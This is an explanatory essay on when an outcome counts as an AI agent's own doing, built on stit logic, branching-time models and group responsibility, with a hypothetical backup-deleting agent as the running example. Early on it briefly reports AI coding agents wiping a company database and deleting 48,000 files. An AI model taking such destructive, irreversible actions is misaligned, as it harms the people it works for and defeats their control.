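# Attributing Outcomes to an AI Agent's Own Choices Rather Than to Chance or Environment

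## What does it mean to say that an outcome was an agent's own doing?

In the philosophy of action, an agent is anything that can act, which includes people and, on many accounts, animals, companies and machines. An outcome is an agent's own doing when it came about through the agent's choices. If a driver steers into a hedge to avoid a dog, hitting the hedge is the driver's own doing, but if the car slides into the hedge on ice, the collision is mostly something that happened to the driver.

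Lawyers and ethicists have dealt with such cases for centuries, and people who build, test and use AI agents now face them too. These agents are programs that pursue a goal by operating other software, for example to delete files, buy tickets or change databases. When something goes wrong, someone has to work out whether the agent did it or whether the fault lies with its instructions, the equipment or bad luck.

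### The lost backup

Suppose a company runs a maintenance agent, an AI program whose job is to keep space free on a server. The agent finds an old folder that happens to hold the only copy of a backup. It has three options with different risks.

| What the agent does with the folder | Cases in 100 in which the company loses the backup |
| --- | --- |
| Deletes it | 100 |
| Compresses it | 10 |
| Leaves it alone | 1 (the disk fails) |

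The next morning the backup is gone. Whose doing was it?

If the agent deleted the folder, the loss seems clearly its own doing, because deletion made the loss certain and the backup would probably have survived under either of the other options. If the agent left the folder alone and the disk failed, the loss seems just as clearly to be the company's bad luck. The case where the agent compressed the folder is harder. Compression raised the risk of loss from 1 in 100 to 10 in 100, but it does no harm 90 times in 100. Some people would say that the agent lost the backup, and others that it took a risk that turned out badly. Everyday language has no firm rule for choosing between these descriptions.

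The missing backup looks the same in all three cases, so inspecting the damage will not help much in telling them apart. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, make a similar point about movement. A sponge larva can swim toward light, dodge threats and find a place on a reef to anchor. A grain of sand in the current may follow much the same path. The two differ in how the path came about, because the larva uses its own resources to get somewhere, while the water merely pushes the sand.

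Knowing which option the agent took also doesn't settle whether the outcome was its own doing. Suppose the server kept no log, and the agent was equally likely to delete, compress or leave the folder. Over 300 such nights, 100 for each option, the company would lose the backup on 111, and on 100 of those the agent would have deleted the folder. An investigator who knew only that the backup was lost could therefore be about 90% sure that the agent had deleted the folder. That conclusion is useful, but it concerns the agent's choice, not how the choice was connected to the loss. Even if a complete log showed that the agent compressed the folder, the investigator would still have to decide whether the loss was the agent's doing.

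The agent's choice is one of four kinds of thing that can decide whether the backup survives. Other agents' choices also matter, since an administrator might copy the folder to another machine that same evening. Chance plays a part, here through the disk. Finally, some conditions hold before the agent does anything. Somebody put the only copy of the backup in a folder that looked like rubbish, and somebody gave the program permission to delete things. People made those choices, but by the night in question nobody can undo them. Logicians who study action call such facts settled, and use "nature" for whatever decides between possible futures apart from the agents.

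The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) notes that an agent usually cannot choose a single future and make it happen, but can rule some futures out. Deleting the folder rules out every future in which the backup survives. Compressing it rules out the futures in which the folder stays as it was, but leaves open whether the backup survives. Sometimes an agent has no choice to make. The logician Nuel Belnap suspected that most people are in that position most of the time, and his *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (1991) gives sleep as the clear case.

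The maintenance agent is hypothetical, but companies have had similar incidents. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Cursor, an AI coding tool, had wiped a company's database in 9 seconds and then apologized. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that an agent running on Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and had also apologized.

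The apologies are weak evidence about who did what, because a program that produces text can apologize for a deletion that somebody else's faulty script carried out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an outcome as the final state of the environment at the end of a trial, regardless of what the agent has written about it. If a booking agent says it has reserved a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

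### How a language-model agent works

Most AI agents now in use run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. In an example from Willison's *How coding agents work*, the words "the cat sat on the" and a trailing space become six integers. The model computes a probability for each token that might come next. In a step called sampling, the software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds the new token to the sequence, and the model repeats the computation. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) lists the usual variants, in which engineers restrict the draw to the most probable tokens, make the probabilities more or less sharply peaked, or always take the top token, which removes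 the randomness from this step. With random sampling, the same prompt can lead to different text on different runs.

So far the model produces only text. To let it act, developers surround it with a scaffold (many say "harness"), software that gives the model instructions and a list of tools, such as a command for deleting files. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, in the format the instructions specify, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This is a tool call, and an agent consists of many of them in a loop. The model keeps nothing between calls to the model, so the scaffold has to resend the whole conversation each time. Willison notes that a basic loop takes only a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes far more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits scaffolding with letting agents plan,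 remember details and pursue goals with much less human oversight.

In the maintenance agent's case, the scaffold gives the model an instruction to free up space and a listing of the disk. From the same prompt, one series of draws may lead to a delete command and another to a compress command. Chance therefore enters first in the sampling, before any command has run, and later in the hardware. A failing disk is plainly a matter of luck for the agent. It is much less clear whether the sampling is too, since it is part of how the program arrives at a command. Keshet holds that randomness of this sort brings "indeterminacy, not authorship".

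The meaning of "agent" varies. When Anthropic's engineers evaluate an agent, they evaluate the scaffold and the model together. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), "AI agent" refers only to the coordinating wrapper, while the model is an outside supplier of recommendations and the tools are independent services. On this definition, if the model recommends deleting a folder, the wrapper is responsible for accepting the recommendation. Anthropic's usage doesn't separate the two steps in this way, because the recommendation and its acceptance both happen inside the agent.

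### Attribution, responsibility and consciousness

Attributing the lost backup to the maintenance agent means only that the loss came from what the agent chose. Holding the agent responsible goes further, because it means that the agent should answer for the loss. Keshet gives the example of a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The person's body helps cause the harm, but we do not ordinarily blame them as we would blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend. In Keshet's view, a morally responsible agent must be able to regard its actions as its own and stand by them or disown them. Keshet argues that language models cannot do this, so responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. Someone who thinks language models do have this ability can still accept the distinction between attribution and responsibility.

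Blame is even narrower than responsibility, because an agent can be responsible for something good, and an agent that caused harm may have an excuse. For example, the maintenance agent's instructions may have described the folder as safe to delete.

Both of these questions depend on attribution. It would make no sense to blame the agent for the night when it left the folder alone and the disk failed, or to look for an excuse before knowing that there is something to excuse. Attribution can be settled without answering either question, so the company may know that the agent lost the backup and still not know whether to retrain the program, discipline an administrator or sue a supplier.

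Consciousness is only loosely connected to agency. Chai and Railton break agency down into seven capacities, including representing the surroundings, having goals, planning, learning from feedback and working without outside control. A system can have each to a different degree. They would call a robot vacuum cleaner a low-grade agent, but they see little reason at present to think that AI agents have felt experience. Conversely, a patient who is awake but completely paralyzed is conscious but can bring about almost nothing. Attribution matters to the debate over machine consciousness mainly because so much of the evidence is behavior. Anyone who takes a program's apology as a sign of regret assumes that the apology originated with the program, and not with a developer who wrote "apologize for errors" into its instructions.

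Some philosophers would reject this question for language models, because they deny that these systems are agents. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, summarizes a symposium in May 2026 at which Anandi Hattiangadi argued that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and so are not agents in any meaningful sense. Xabier Barandiaran also concluded that current AI systems are not agents, because an agent must maintain itself and outcomes must matter to it. Jeff Sebo proposed that we stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents and ask instead which kind of agency is at issue: minimal (goal-directed behavior with some autonomy), intentional (with beliefs and desires as well) or rational (with the ability to reflect on those beliefs and desires and revise them).

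Sebo's approach looks more useful for the lost backup. If Hattiangadi is right, "the agent's own doing" means less for a program than for a person. Even so, a loss caused by a delete command would still differ from one caused by a worn-out disk, and the company would want to know which had occurred.

Intuition is an unreliable guide to whether an outcome was an agent's own doing. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which participants rated how much a human and an AI system had each caused an outcome and how much blame each deserved. One experiment split the AI system into a language model and an agentic tool. When the system had little agency, participants rated the human as the main cause and the most blameworthy. When it had a medium amount, they rated the agentic tool above both the human and the language model.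 In the medium-agency scenarios, participants also rated the AI as less of a cause when they read about its components than when they read about a single system. Describing the system differently probably should not change how people rate its causal role, and the fact that it does is a good reason to want a definition.

### Where the formal approach comes from

Attempts to state such a definition in logic have a long history, with a very long interruption. Belnap traces them to Anselm of Canterbury, who argued in about 1100 that to do anything is either to make something so or to make something not so. On this view, we describe an action by its result. "The agent deleted a folder" becomes "the agent made it so that the backup is gone", which is the form that a question about attribution needs.

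Logicians returned to the idea in the twentieth century, largely because they wanted to state legal and moral obligations exactly. In 1957, Stig Kanger used "sees to it that" without comment in a formula about what someone ought to do. Georg Henrik von Wright developed a separate logic of action in 1963, but it conflated action with change. In the 1970s Ingmar Pörn, a student of Kanger's, combined two requirements: the result must be necessary given something the agent does, and it must depend on the agent's action. Belnap thought this promising but complained that nobody had clearly explained the underlying relations between possible situations.

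In 1969, Brian Chellas gave the first explicit account of when a "sees to it that" sentence is true. Roughly, an agent sees to something if that thing holds in every course of events under the agent's control or responsive to its actions. Chellas later conceded in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency* (1992) that, on this account, every agent sees to whatever had to be so anyway. If the disk had failed for good the day before, the maintenance agent would count as seeing to the loss of the backup no matter what it did with the folder. Chellas came to find results of this kind "difficult to believe".

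Belnap and Michael Perloff avoided them in 1988 by placing agents' choices in a tree of possible futures. In their account, roughly, an agent sees to it that something happens if its choice guarantees the outcome and the outcome was not already inevitable. They shortened "sees to it that" to "stit", which is now the name for the whole family of theories. The notation helps separate claims that are easy to confuse in English. An agent that leaves the folder alone does not see to it that the company loses the backup, but it does not see to it that the company keeps the backup either, because the disk may still fail.

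Belnap's version of the definition also leaves open whether any intention lies behind the choice. This makes it easier to apply to software, but Belnap was wary of doing so and held that programs and starter motors act only in a wide sense of the word. After a lecture on parallel processing, Belnap once asked the speaker, a well-known computer scientist, whether the lecture's talk of "agents" was anything more than an idle metaphor, and the speaker was aghast at the question.

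## How do branching-time models define bringing something about?

Stit theories give "sees to it that" an exact meaning by first describing a world whose future is open and then adding agents to it. An agent's choice rules out some possible futures. The agent has brought about an outcome only if it occurs in all the futures that remain.

### The tree of possible futures

The model starts with moments ordered by an "earlier than" relation. A moment is the state of the whole world at one point in one course of events. The most important rule is that if two different moments both come before a third, one of them comes before the other. This prevents two separate pasts from leading into the same moment but allows one moment to lead into several separate futures, so the moments form a tree that branches only toward the future.

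A history is one complete path through the tree. Formally, it is a set of moments in which one of any two is earlier than the other, and to which no further moment can be added without breaking that order. Histories that pass through the same moment share everything up to that moment and divide at some point afterwards. Belnap took this branching to be an objective feature of the world, not a result of human ignorance. Whether a computer program needs physical branching of this kind is a separate question.

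At 2 a.m., the maintenance agent has found the old folder but has not yet issued a command. A tree with six histories is enough to model this situation.

| History | What the agent does | What happens next | Backup at 9 a.m. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | Deletes the folder | The company notices the same day | Gone |
| h2 | Deletes the folder | The company notices a week later | Gone |
| h3 | Compresses it | The compressed copy is corrupt | Gone |
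| h4 | Compresses it | The compressed copy is sound | Safe |
| h5 | Leaves it alone | The disk fails | Gone |
| h6 | Leaves it alone | The disk keeps working | Safe |

At 2 a.m., the sentence "The backup will be gone at 9" is true on four of the histories and false on h4 and h6, so it has no single truth value at that moment. Stit theories therefore evaluate a sentence at a moment on a history, written m/h. *Session 8*, a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, gives an everyday example in which its author plans to make pizza later. "I will make pizza" is true on the history in which the author sticks to the plan and false on the one in which the author settles for instant noodles.

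Other sentences have the same truth value on every history through a moment. "The folder holds the only copy" is true at 2 a.m. on all six histories. Such a sentence is settled at that moment. Logicians write □A for "A is settled" and ◇A for "A is still possible", which means that A is true on at least one history through the moment. What is settled changes over time. The loss of the backup is not settled at 2 a.m., but it is settled by 9 a.m. on h5, because the disk has failed and every history through that moment contains the failure.

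### What a choice does to the tree

For each agent and moment, a choice function divides the histories through that moment into non-empty choice cells, with each history in exactly one cell. At 2 a.m. the maintenance agent's cells are {h1, h2} for deleting, {h3, h4} for compressing and {h5, h6} for leaving the folder alone. The cell that contains the actual history represents what the agent actually does.

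This is a thin notion of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that stit theory usually has no separate category of actions. In the model, deleting the folder is just the set of futures that are still open once the agent deletes it. The cell stands for one particular deletion at 2 a.m. on one night, not for a kind of act the agent could repeat, and the model treats that deletion as taking no time.

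The cells for deleting, compressing and leaving each contain two histories because which one occurs also depends on something other than the agent's present choice. Whether the compressed copy is corrupt depends on nature, and the company's staff decide when to look for the backup. Similarly, in *Session 8* a runner's finishing time depends partly on the weather, and the number of students who read a blog post depends on the students.

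The agent's own later choices also keep cells large. Belnap adopts P. Kremer's rule against choosing between undivided histories. If two histories still share a later moment, the agent cannot now keep one and exclude the other. For example, if the agent will decide at 3 a.m. whether to test the compressed copy, its choice at 2 a.m. cannot separate the histories in which it runs the test from those in which it doesn't. To pick out a single history, an agent would have to settle in one act every later accident, everyone else's decisions and all of its own later decisions.

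At the other extreme, an agent with no choice to make has a single cell, which contains every history through the moment. With several agents, the theory adds the independence assumption that every combination of their simultaneous choices is possible.

Nature has no cells in this model. Belnap conceded that treating Nature as another agent sometimes makes the mathematics easier, but he did not think philosophy gained anything by saying that Nature sees to what no agent controls. So when the disk fails on h5, there need not be an agent that brought the failure about.

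### The Chellas stit and the deliberative stit

The simplest definition of agency requires only that the chosen option guarantee the outcome. Let α be an agent and A any sentence.

> In **Chellas stit**, [α cstit: A] is true at m/h if A is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the same choice cell as h for α at m.

This is the reliability condition. If the maintenance agent deletes the folder, the backup is gone on both h1 and h2, so the agent sees to it that the backup will be gone at 9 a.m. Compressing the folder does not meet the condition, because the backup survives on h4. This is true even on h3, where the compressed copy is corrupt and the company loses the backup. Reliability fails if even one history in the chosen cell lacks the outcome, whatever actually happens.

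The operator derives from Chellas's original, which lacked the independence assumption, as Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) note in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*. The modern version still implies that every agent sees to whatever is settled. The deliberative stit adds a requirement that removes this implication.

The **deliberative stit** formula [α dstit: A] is true at m/h if [α cstit: A] is true at m/h and A is false at m/h″ for at least one history h″ through m.

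The added clause is the freedom condition. Belnap credits the definition to Franz von Kutschera, who published it in 1986, and to John Horty, who later introduced it independently. In *The deliberative stit*, Belnap and Horty (1995) used it to study omission, ability and obligation. The name alludes to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate only about future events that could turn out otherwise.

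We can define each operator using the other and the notion of "settled". In the formulas below, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ↔ means "if and only if".

> [α dstit: A] ↔ [α cstit: A] ∧ ¬□A
>
> [α cstit: A] ↔ [α dstit: A] ∨ □A

The upper line restates the definition, since "A is false on some history through m" and "A is not settled at m" are the same claim. For the lower line, suppose an agent's choice guarantees A. Then either A is settled, or the agent also meets the freedom condition and so deliberatively sees to A. Conversely, if A is settled, it holds on every history through the moment, including every history in the cell the agent chooses. Logicians tend to take the Chellas stit as basic because it obeys simpler laws, but taking the deliberative stit as basic instead would make no substantive difference.

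### The lost backup again

The two conditions give these results for the outcome "the backup will be gone at 9 a.m.", judged at 2 a.m.

| State of the disk at 2 a.m. | What the agent does | Reliability | Freedom | Does the agent deliberatively see to the loss? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working | Deletes the folder | Holds | Holds | Yes |
| Working | Compresses it | Fails | Holds | No |
| Working | Leaves it alone | Fails | Holds | No |
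| Already dead | Any of the three | Holds | Fails | No |

The last row needs a different tree, in which the disk died at midnight and the backup is missing at 9 on every history through 2 a.m. All three options then meet the reliability condition, but none meets the freedom condition. This case could easily mislead an investigator, because the log may show a delete command at 2 a.m. and the backup may be missing at 9 even though the agent did not bring about the loss.

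Whether an agent brought about an outcome depends heavily on how the outcome is worded. Suppose an agent deletes a backup folder at 2 a.m. from a disk that is working but certain to fail at 5 a.m. The agent does not see to it that the backup is gone at 9, because that was already settled. It does see to it that the backup is gone at 3, which was not settled. The difference matters because somebody might have needed the backup between 3 and 5. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to specify the outcome, including its time, before asking who brought it about.

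The two conditions also ignore probabilities, so the table treats compressing the folder and leaving it alone alike, although compressing is riskier.

### Looking back from the outcome

Belnap and Perloff's 1988 definition, now known as the achievement stit, works backward from the outcome. If the backup is gone at 9 a.m., the question is whether some earlier choice guaranteed this. Answering it requires comparing 9 a.m. on the actual history with 9 a.m. on the others. Belnap therefore adds instants, which are horizontal cuts through the tree. Each history crosses each instant at exactly one moment, so "9 a.m." names a row of alternative moments.

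> An **achievement stit** statement, [α astit: A], is true at a moment m if there is an earlier moment w, the witness, such that (1) A is settled true at every moment that lies at the same instant as m and on a history in the cell α chose at w, and (2) there is a moment at the same instant as m, on a history through w, at which A is not settled true.

Belnap calls a moment of the kind described in clause 2 a "counter". If the agent deletes the folder, the witness is the choice at 2 a.m. The backup is gone at 9 a.m. on both h1 and h2. The 9 a.m. moment on h6 is a counter because the folder is intact there.

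The achievement stit and the deliberative stit agree in this simple case, but they apply at different times. The loss is settled by 9 a.m., so nobody deliberatively sees to it then. The deliberative stit applies at 2 a.m., to a sentence in the future tense. An investigator who arrives in the morning can either use the achievement stit and look for a witness moment, or consider each earlier choice and apply the deliberative stit there.

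Chellas proved that an outcome has only one witness for a given agent and history. If there were two, the choice at the earlier one would guarantee the outcome on every history in its cell. No agent can choose between undivided histories, so every history through the later moment would lie inside that cell. The outcome would therefore already be bound to happen by the later moment, which would have no counter and so could not be a witness.

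This has an odd consequence for work done in many steps. Suppose the maintenance agent deletes fifty files one at a time and could stop before each command. The definition makes the fiftieth choice the witness for "all fifty files are gone", because the agent could still have stopped after any earlier one. But an investigator would probably be more interested in how the agent came to start.

There may also be no last choice. In Belnap's example, a runner finishes a mile in exactly ten minutes but could have dropped out at moments ever closer to the finish. No single decision to keep running guaranteed the result, so the original definition implies that the runner did not bring it about. Belnap fixed this by allowing a whole chain of moments to serve as the witness. A program that issues its commands one by one has a last command before the outcome, so the original definition is usually enough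 for software.

Chellas found a harder problem, which arises when the outcome comes later than the choice. An agent can see to it that something has happened without ever having seen to it that the thing was happening. Suppose that at 2 a.m. the agent can schedule a clean-up script or not, and that if it does, the server runs the script at either 3:00 or 3:30, at random. At 9 a.m. the agent counts as seeing to it that the script has run, because its choice guaranteed that and the alternative did not. But the agent never saw to it that the script was running, because at each possible run time the script was running on only one of the two histories in the chosen cell.

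Chellas regarded this as a defect in the theory and suggested requiring the choices to continue almost up to the moment of the outcome. The result seems less troubling for scheduled tasks, since the agent did ensure that the script would run at some time, though not when it would run. At 2 a.m., the deliberative stit expresses this in the future tense. It also rules out an agent seeing to something in the past in cases like this one, because by then it is settled whether the script has run.

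### Ability, refraining and "could have done otherwise"

An agent is able to see to A if it does see to A on some history through the present moment, written ◇[α dstit: A]. This means that A is not already settled and that at least one of the agent's options, or cells, guarantees A. Ability differs from luck because A must hold on every history in that cell. At 2 a.m. the maintenance agent is able to see to the loss of the backup, because it can delete the folder, but it is not able to see to the backup's survival, because none of its options guarantees that.

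This affects what it makes sense to tell an agent to do. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) compares several versions of the principle that people are obliged to do only what they can do. In traditional stit logics of obligation, an agent can be obliged to bring about a result only if one of its choices would guarantee that result. By that standard, the company cannot oblige the maintenance agent to see to it that the backup survives, but it can oblige the agent not to delete the folder. The paper also considers a further requirement that the agent be able to refrain from fulfilling the obligation, which excludes duties the agent would satisfy whatever it did. That requirement is not sufficient by itself, because it would allow an obligation to create a lunar eclipse, which anyone can violate but no one can fulfill.

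Refraining is more than not doing. Whatever a student does this afternoon, the student will not see to it that it rains, but nobody would say that the student refrained from making it rain. *Session 9*, from the same Bochum course, gives two ways to add what is missing. On one, an agent refrains from seeing to A if it does not see to A but could have. On the other, an agent refrains if it sees to it that it does not see to A:

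> [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: A]]

The two definitions are equivalent. Within one choice cell, the agent sees to A on every history or on none, because each condition holds on all of those histories or on none. So if the agent does not see to A, its choice guarantees that it does not. If it also had an option that amounts to seeing to A, then its not seeing to A was not inevitable, and the freedom condition holds too. The reasoning also works in reverse.

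When the maintenance agent compresses the folder, it refrains from seeing to the loss, even on h3, where the backup is lost. Refraining in this sense means passing up an option that would have guaranteed the outcome, so an agent can refrain and still cause the outcome by bad luck or carelessness. A company that told its agent to "refrain from losing the backup" would presumably want it to do more than pass up such an option.

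*Session 9* also proves the principle, which goes back to Aristotle, that an agent can do something exactly when it can also refrain from it. If an agent can see to A, then A is false on some history through the moment. The cell that contains this history does not guarantee A, so the agent would refrain by choosing that cell.

Belnap asks whether someone could refrain from refraining from juggling sixteen balls and still not juggle them. This is impossible with the deliberative stit. Such a person is able to refrain, and so is also able to juggle the balls, and anyone who has that ability and is not refraining must be juggling them. The achievement stit allows one strange exception, a "Busy Chooser" who makes infinitely many real choices within a limited period of time. Belnap drew a picture of such a case but admitted to not understanding it intuitively.

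These definitions help clarify what "the agent could have done otherwise" might mean. If an agent sees to an outcome, that outcome could have failed to occur, but Belnap observes that this is a fact about the world and does not yet establish anything about ability. It does not follow that the agent could have seen to the opposite. For example, an agent that deletes the folder sees to the loss of the backup, even though it had no option that would have guaranteed the backup's survival.

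With the deliberative stit, the agent always could have refrained, since the ability to bring something about and the ability to refrain come together. With the achievement stit, it sometimes could not. For example, if the agent leaves the folder alone at 2 a.m., the disk may fill up by 3, and the agent would then get a second chance to delete the folder. Leaving it alone at 2 does not guarantee that the agent will not destroy the backup an hour later, so no single choice at 2 counts as refraining from the loss. The agent does have a strategy, which is to leave the folder alone both times, but Belnap thought this "a long way" from what most experts on free will have meant by the phrase. The deliberative stit gives a more generous answer only because it applies to one choice at a time, so an agent that leaves the folder alone at 2 and deletes it at 3 still refrained at 2.

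### Logical truths and unwanted consequences

"Either the backup is gone at 9 or it is not" is true on every history. Any choice guarantees it, so every agent always sees to it under the Chellas stit. The deliberative stit also requires a history on which the statement is false, so no agent ever sees to it under that definition. According to *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023), the usual reason for including a freedom condition in definitions of responsibility is that no agent should be responsible for the fact that 1 + 1 = 2.

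The same condition means that an agent can deliberatively see to something without seeing to everything that follows from it. Suppose the maintenance agent deletes the folder and so sees to it that "the folder held the company's only copy and will be gone by 9". It follows logically that the folder held the only copy, but the agent did not see to that, because somebody else had settled it long before 2 a.m. *Session 9* proves the general point with a model of just two histories and an agent who can choose either. In this model, p is true on both histories and q is true only on the one the agent chooses. The agent sees to "p and q", which would have been false on the other history, but does not see to p, because p is true whichever history the agent chooses.

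Investigators often describe an accident in a single sentence that mixes what the agent did with the circumstances it found. The freedom condition keeps those circumstances from being attributed to the agent. In Belnap's example, someone can see to it that an injured man has a bandage without seeing to it that there is an injured man.

Chellas did not accept the illustration. He read the sentence as ordinarily meaning that there is an injured man and someone sees to it that *he* has a bandage. The injury then lies outside the scope of "sees to it that", and nothing unwelcome follows even without a freedom condition. Chellas also thought that the inference from a whole to its parts sounds right. For example, if I see to it that Alphonse is in Alabama and Betty buys a brick, then I see to it that Alphonse is in Alabama. He was even willing to accept that a person who sees to anything thereby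 sees to it that 0 = 0, as "a sort of trivial pursuit". He concluded that the freedom condition is not part of the meaning of "sees to it that".

Chellas may be right about English, but the deliberative stit blocks fewer ordinary inferences than his example suggests. Suppose an agent deliberatively sees to A, and B follows from A. Then B holds throughout the chosen cell, because A does. If B was not already settled, the agent also meets the freedom condition for B, and so deliberatively sees to B. The inference fails only when B was already settled. In his example, the inference about Alabama holds as long as Alphonse might have been elsewhere and Betty might have kept her money. Anyone who can express "settled" can also define either operator from the other, so someone who shares Chellas's view of the English phrase can still use the deliberative stit to ask whose doing something was.

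### Must the agent have been able to prevent the outcome?

A different criticism is that the freedom condition is too weak, because it requires only that the outcome could have failed to happen and does not mention an agent. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) makes this point about a definition by the logician Ming Xu, which does not require that the agent had a strategy to prevent the outcome. Some later definitions do require this. In *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023), an agent is causally responsible for bringing something about only if it saw to it and could have prevented it. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) reports that recent work in AI interprets "could have done otherwise" as having had a strategy, at some point in the process, to prevent the outcome.

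The deliberative stit answers part of the criticism by requiring reliability as well as freedom. If the outcome holds throughout the chosen cell and fails on some history through the moment, that history must belong to another of the same agent's cells. The agent therefore had an option under which the outcome might not have happened. *Session 9* uses this to prove that replacing "the outcome could have failed" with "the agent could have failed to guarantee the outcome" gives the same operator. An agent with only one option can never satisfy the deliberative stit, however much the future depends on other people or on chance.

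The remaining part of the objection is that the other option may only have put the outcome at risk. But requiring an option that would certainly have prevented the outcome gives bad results in the running example. Because the disk can fail, none of the maintenance agent's options guarantees that the backup survives. Under this requirement, the agent could not have prevented the loss, so it would not be causally responsible even when it deleted the only copy. Almost every real system has some small risk of failure that no option removes, so the requirement would excuse nearly everybody.

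The ability to prevent an outcome is more informative when it replaces reliability. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* describes "counterfactual responsibility", under which an agent is responsible for something if it happened and the agent had a strategy that could have prevented it. Suppose the disk could not fail, so leaving the folder alone would certainly have saved the backup. An agent that compressed the folder and got a corrupt copy would be counterfactually responsible for the loss, though it did not see to it that the backup was lost. This fits the common feeling that the agent took a needless risk. The stit definition does not capture that feeling, because it concerns what a choice guaranteed and not what the agent could have avoided.

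The objection still has some force when the outcome was very likely whatever the agent chose. Suppose the disk is failing at 2 a.m., and the backup has only 1 chance in 100 of lasting until morning if the agent leaves the folder alone, and none if the agent compresses or deletes the folder. An agent that deletes the folder still meets both conditions, so it counts as seeing to the loss just as it would if the disk were almost new.

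## When several agents act, which of them brought the outcome about?

So far, nature has been the only other influence on the maintenance agent's outcomes. Now suppose an administrator is awake at 2 a.m. and can lock the disk at the same moment the agent sends its command. A locked disk rejects every deletion. Suppose also that the disk cannot fail, so chance plays no part.

| | The administrator locks the disk | The administrator does not lock it |
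| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent sends a delete command | Backup safe | Backup gone |
| The agent leaves the folder alone | Backup safe | Backup safe |

Each row is one of the agent's choice cells, and each column is one of the administrator's. On the night of the loss, the agent sends the command and the administrator does not lock the disk. By the definitions for a single agent, neither sees to the loss, because the agent's row and the administrator's column each include a history on which the backup is safe. Only the square where the row and column meet guarantees the loss.

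Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, extended stit theory to such cases by treating that square as the pair's choice. They credit the picture of rows and columns to the mathematician John von Neumann. In general, a group's choice is the set of histories that all its members' choices leave open, which is the intersection of their choice cells.

> A group G **deliberatively sees to** A at m/h if A is true on every history in the intersection of the cells its members choose at m, and false on at least one history through m.

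The agent and the administrator therefore jointly bring about the loss. They don't need a shared plan, and neither has to know that the other exists.

### Who was enough, and who was needed?

Sergot (2021), in *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit*, tests the definition on an example in which two people press buttons at the same moment and a bomb goes off. If either button is enough, the case is one of overdetermination, and each person individually sees to the explosion, because each choice guarantees it and it would not have happened if both had held back. If the bomb needs both buttons, which Sergot calls underdetermination, the pair sees to the explosion but neither person does so individually.

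The group definition is too broad because it counts bystanders. If two people see to an explosion, a group made up of those two and a passing cyclist also sees to it. This is because adding a member to a group can only shrink the intersection, so any outcome that held in all of its histories still does. To exclude the cyclist, Belnap and Perloff define a stricter kind of joint agency, in which no smaller group within the group would have been enough.

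A group of this kind is a minimal sufficient group. Anyone who belongs to at least one such group is a contributor to the outcome, and everyone else is a mere bystander. A contributor need not have done much. In Sergot's example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, the contributors to the Leave result were the people who voted Leave and the people who abstained. Leave voters were a minority of the electorate, so their votes alone did not guarantee the result. Enough people who could have voted Remain also had to stay at home.

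Lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did. This but-for test clears both people when either button was enough, since the other person's press would still have caused the harm. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test for such cases. It treats something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Sergot gives a version for groups, in which a group is necessary for an outcome if everybody's choices together guarantee it but the choices of the people outside the group do not. The group is minimal if no smaller group within it is also necessary.

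| What the bomb needs | Who presses | Minimal sufficient groups | Minimal necessary groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either a or b | a, b | {a}, {b} | {a, b} |
| Both a and b | a, b | {a, b} | {a}, {b} |
| Any two of a, b and c | a, b, c | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} |
| An officer and one of that officer's own technicians | a, b, c | {a, c}, {b, c} | {a, b}, {c} |

The bottom row comes from a longer table of Sergot's. Officers a and b share a designated technician, c, and a also has a second one, d. Everyone except d presses. Officer a and technician c are enough together to set off the bomb, and so are b and c. Without c, the two officers' choices do not guarantee the explosion, so c is necessary alone. The bomb still goes off if either officer is removed, because the other officer and c are enough, so the officers are necessary only as a pair. Agents a, b and c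 are all contributors.

If d presses and c does not, the only minimal sufficient group is {a, d}. Officer b seems to have helped set off the bomb by pressing a button, but did not contribute to the explosion, because b's only technician, c, did not press.

In each row, the same people appear in both of the last two columns. Sergot states that this is always so if the outcome was not already settled. A group is necessary exactly when it shares a member with every sufficient group, since otherwise the people outside it would be enough without it. Removing anyone from a minimal necessary group therefore leaves a group that shares no member with some minimal sufficient group. The full group did share a member with that sufficient group, so that member must be the person removed.

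For the converse, suppose x belongs to a minimal sufficient group S, and let N be the group made up of x and everyone outside S. Any sufficient group that shared no member with N would fit inside S without x, and then S would not be minimal. So N is necessary. Remove members from N until it is a minimal necessary group. It must still share a member with S, and that member can only be x, so x belongs to a minimal necessary group.

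An investigator can therefore ask either who was enough or who was needed and arrive at the same list of contributors.

### Can every combination of choices happen?

The grid for the agent and the administrator has no empty squares, as the independence assumption requires. Ming Xu defends this requirement by arguing that an agent really has an option only if taking it is up to that agent alone, so that no one else's simultaneous choice could prevent it. Belnap and Perloff argue from causation that one agent's choice can limit another's options only if it comes earlier, in the causal past of the other's choice. They thought that any counterexample would have to be as peculiar as the quantum phenomenon described by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, in which distant events are each undetermined yet perfectly correlated.

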